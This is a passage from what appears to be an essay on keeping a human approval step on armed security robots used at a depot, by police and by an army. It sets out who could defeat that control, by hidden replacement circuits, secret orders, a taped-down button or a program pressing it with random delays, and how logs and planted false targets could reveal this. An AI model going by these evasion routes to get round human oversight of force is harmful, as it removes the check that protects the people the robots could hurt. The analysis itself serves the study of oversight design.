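| The maker | Persuade the auditor to sign an update, or send technicians to every robot | The auditor, and the owner |
| Both together | Replace the circuit and hide it at inspections | The auditor and the insurer, if the inspections are good |
| The government | Pass a law or order a different robot | Everyone, unless the order is secret |

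The approval button is the easiest part of the system to defeat. An owner who is short of staff could tape it down or have a program press it, and every approval would still carry a valid signature. A log would reveal the program if approvals always came at the same interval after an alarm, but might not if the program used random delays. Planting false targets would help, since a program that approves everything would approve those too.

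The depot can accept all these measures because waiting does little harm there. If jamming stops the launcher, the robot can still light up the yard and call the police. A police force could accept most of them too, and has stronger reasons to, because it must justify each use of force. The log would sometimes protect its officers as well as the people they use force against.

An army would keep less of this arrangement. It can't tell an insurer every hour what its robots are doing, and a private auditor can't inspect a gun at the front. A launcher that stops when the enemy jams it would also be useless in the attacks it was built to counter. The army could keep the separate circuit on robots that fire at people and leave it off those that shoot only at missiles and drones. An inspector from outside the chain of command could do part of the auditor's work, with access to secret logs and a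 duty to report to Congress.

The army can also order its mechanics to bypass the circuit, which might take a day for each robot and wouldn't have to involve the company. The company would then have kept its promise, but the people facing the robot would be no better off.
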